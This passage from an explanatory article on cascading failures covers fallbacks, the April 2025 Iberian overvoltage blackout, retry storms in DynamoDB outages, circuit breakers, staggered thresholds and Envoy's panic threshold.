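Often the best fallback is the last value that worked. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified two places where a sensible default would have kept traffic flowing: the code that read the file, and the connection between the bot filter and the main program. According to the completion report, also titled *Code Orange*, by May 2026 Cloudflare's systems were designed to reuse the last working value ("fail stale") where possible and otherwise to fail open or closed, depending on the service. Reusing old data suits a list of bot features, which is nearly as good after an hour, but it could be disastrous for a trading program relying on an hour-old share price.

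A fallback also has to start at the right moment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon's account of its October 2025 cloud outage, describes a support site that could bypass an account-data system if that system's responses failed. During the outage the system still responded, but with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and the site locked out legitimate customers.

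### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage.

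NESO, Britain's grid operator, explains that power plants disconnect themselves at high voltage to protect their equipment. This is sensible for each plant, but many plants also hold the voltage down while they are connected by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others.

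Most of Spain's wind and solar plants strengthened this loop because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and voltage rises | About 500 MW |
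| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the European grid | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |

The first two trips were 19 seconds apart, and the third followed a second later. Operators still had equipment in reserve that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand, which took too long. They had disconnected some of it only minutes before, because the voltage dipped during oscillations in the grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that other standard steps against those oscillations made the high voltage worse.

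The panel criticised both the rules on disconnection and the settings at individual plants. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. But it required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which many plants could disconnect. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that some plants measured the voltage away from the point where they joined the grid. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten trips broke the applicable rules.

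The transformer near Granada shows why it matters where voltage is measured. It tripped because of the voltage on its 220 kV side, while the 400 kV grid was at a normal 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The same article reports that in October 2025 investigators did not yet know why the two Badajoz substations had tripped. The grid voltage at one of them was 435.4 kV, but the trip may already have affected that reading.

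Automatic load shedding started as designed but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is the sign of too little generation. Shedding load would have saved the ten servers, but on a grid it leaves power lines lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up, so it is the wrong response to overvoltage.

Correct settings would have prevented some trips but probably would not have removed the danger, since even a plant that followed the rules could disconnect at 435 kV. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which makes poor voltage control the more basic fault. Responsibility remains in dispute. In *Red Electrica presents report incident 28 April and proposes recommendations* (2025), Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect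 disconnections". After the final report, the company insisted that it "did not fail".

### Retries that keep a service down

Programs commonly repeat a request if no answer arrives within a time limit. This helps when a single message goes missing, but when a service is overloaded, the repeats slow it further and cause more repeats. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) calls this loop a "spiral of doom". Engineers also call it a retry storm.

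Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Callers retry up to three times, so when a brief fault makes every request time out, the server receives 3,200 attempts a second. The queue becomes so long that every answer arrives too late, and the overload continues after the fault has gone. Engineers have to cut new requests below 250 a second to end it, because each one turns into four attempts.

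Retries also multiply across software layers. If each of three layers makes up to four attempts, one request at the top can become 64 at the bottom. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) therefore advises allowing one retry or none in the lower layers.

In September 2015 a time limit set off a storm of repeated requests in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Its storage servers regularly fetched a list of the data they were responsible for, and a server that didn't receive its list in time stopped taking customers' requests and tried again. A new feature had made some lists much longer, so fetching them took almost all the time allowed. After a brief network fault, many servers requested their lists at once, and the service that supplied them became so slow that even servers unaffected by the fault missed the limit. About 55% of customers' requests failed, according to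 AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. The overload also blocked the commands for adding capacity, so engineers had to pause the storage servers' requests before they could add any.

The October 2025 outage began with a fault in the system that manages DynamoDB's network addresses, which made the database unreachable for almost three hours in Northern Virginia. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to renew its control over each physical machine. When the database came back, so many machines needed renewal that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and almost two hours passed after the database's return before they restricted incoming work and restarted some control computers, which emptied the queues.

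Then automatic health checks, which test servers and take failing ones out of service, began to remove healthy ones. New virtual servers had started work before their network settings arrived, so their checks alternately failed and passed. The alternating results overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. When engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 am, the capacity returned and the connection errors stopped.

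A software circuit breaker is one defence against retry storms. When the recent failure rate exceeds a set level, the calling program stops sending requests and returns an error immediately. After a pause it sends a few trial requests and resumes if they succeed. Brooker (2022), an Amazon engineer, simulated a milder version that stops only the retries. This version added no load at high failure rates, but it could switch back and forth between retrying and not retrying. An adaptive limit behaved more smoothly and seemed to work better at low failure rates, though it added some load at high ones.

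A full circuit breaker can also enlarge an outage. If one of a database's ten servers fails, about 10% of calls fail, and a breaker with a 5% threshold cuts off the nine working servers too.

### Keeping trips from spreading

Staggering the thresholds works only if the gap between neighbouring thresholds is wider than the jump that each trip causes. Suppose the ten servers have limits of 8.2, 8.6 and so on up to 11.8, which still average 10. Losing any one server raises the load on each of the others to 8.9, which trips at least one of the weakest, and the cascade takes down the rest. The simulated traders' stop-losses had the same problem.

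Staggering in time is more practical for retries. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes the current default in Amazon's programming tools, which waits longer after each failure, adds a random delay so that callers don't all retry together, and limits retries with a quota. The delays alone would not have ended the overload at the server with 800 new requests a second, because each request would still have become four attempts, only later.

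Tolerating brief excursions prevents unnecessary trips. The Iberian panel recommends checking that plants have suitable minimum delays before tripping, and that small solar installations can stay connected through short periods of high voltage. The premature trips are good evidence that some delays were too short, though they don't show how much the cascade would have slowed with longer ones. A delay also exposes equipment to any real overvoltage, so it can't last longer than the equipment can withstand.

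Different conditions for tripping and resetting reduce rapid switching. Suppose a healthy server fails half its checks at random. If one failure removes it and one success restores it, it is out of service half the time. If removal and return each take three results in a row, it switches a seventh as often but is still out half the time. If removal takes three failures in a row and return takes one success, it is in service 88% of the time. Returning an overloaded server after one success would be a mistake, because the load would come back before the server had recovered.

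Some of the most direct evidence for capping how much can trip at once comes from Amazon, where disabling the failover restored service. AWS then announced a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which divides traffic among servers, can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.

Envoy's *Panic threshold* documents a similar cap in a widely used program for distributing requests among servers. By default, if fewer than half the servers appear healthy, Envoy ignores the health checks and sends traffic to all of them. Operators can choose to have it send traffic to none instead. Suppose three of the ten servers are broken and the checks have also rejected the other seven as overloaded. Spreading the load over all ten gives each server 8 requests again, so the seven working ones complete 56 of the 80. But if callers retry each failed request once, the total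 rises to 104 and each working server gets 10.4, which is over its limit. This kind of cap suits servers better than generators, because overloaded servers mostly just slow down, while high voltage can damage generators.

Simple tests with inputs over the limit would have caught several of these faults. A trial file with 201 features would have crashed Cloudflare's software during testing. Less than three weeks after that outage, the company used an emergency switch to turn off a set of test rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule, and that using it this time triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The bug affected only the older version of the software, and the November crash had affected only the newer one, so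 running two versions limited the damage both times.

Cloudflare has since held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff, and AWS said it was building tests of the recovery process that had collapsed. Small trips in ordinary operation can also serve as tests if someone investigates them. EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators check the cause of every unexpected generator trip.
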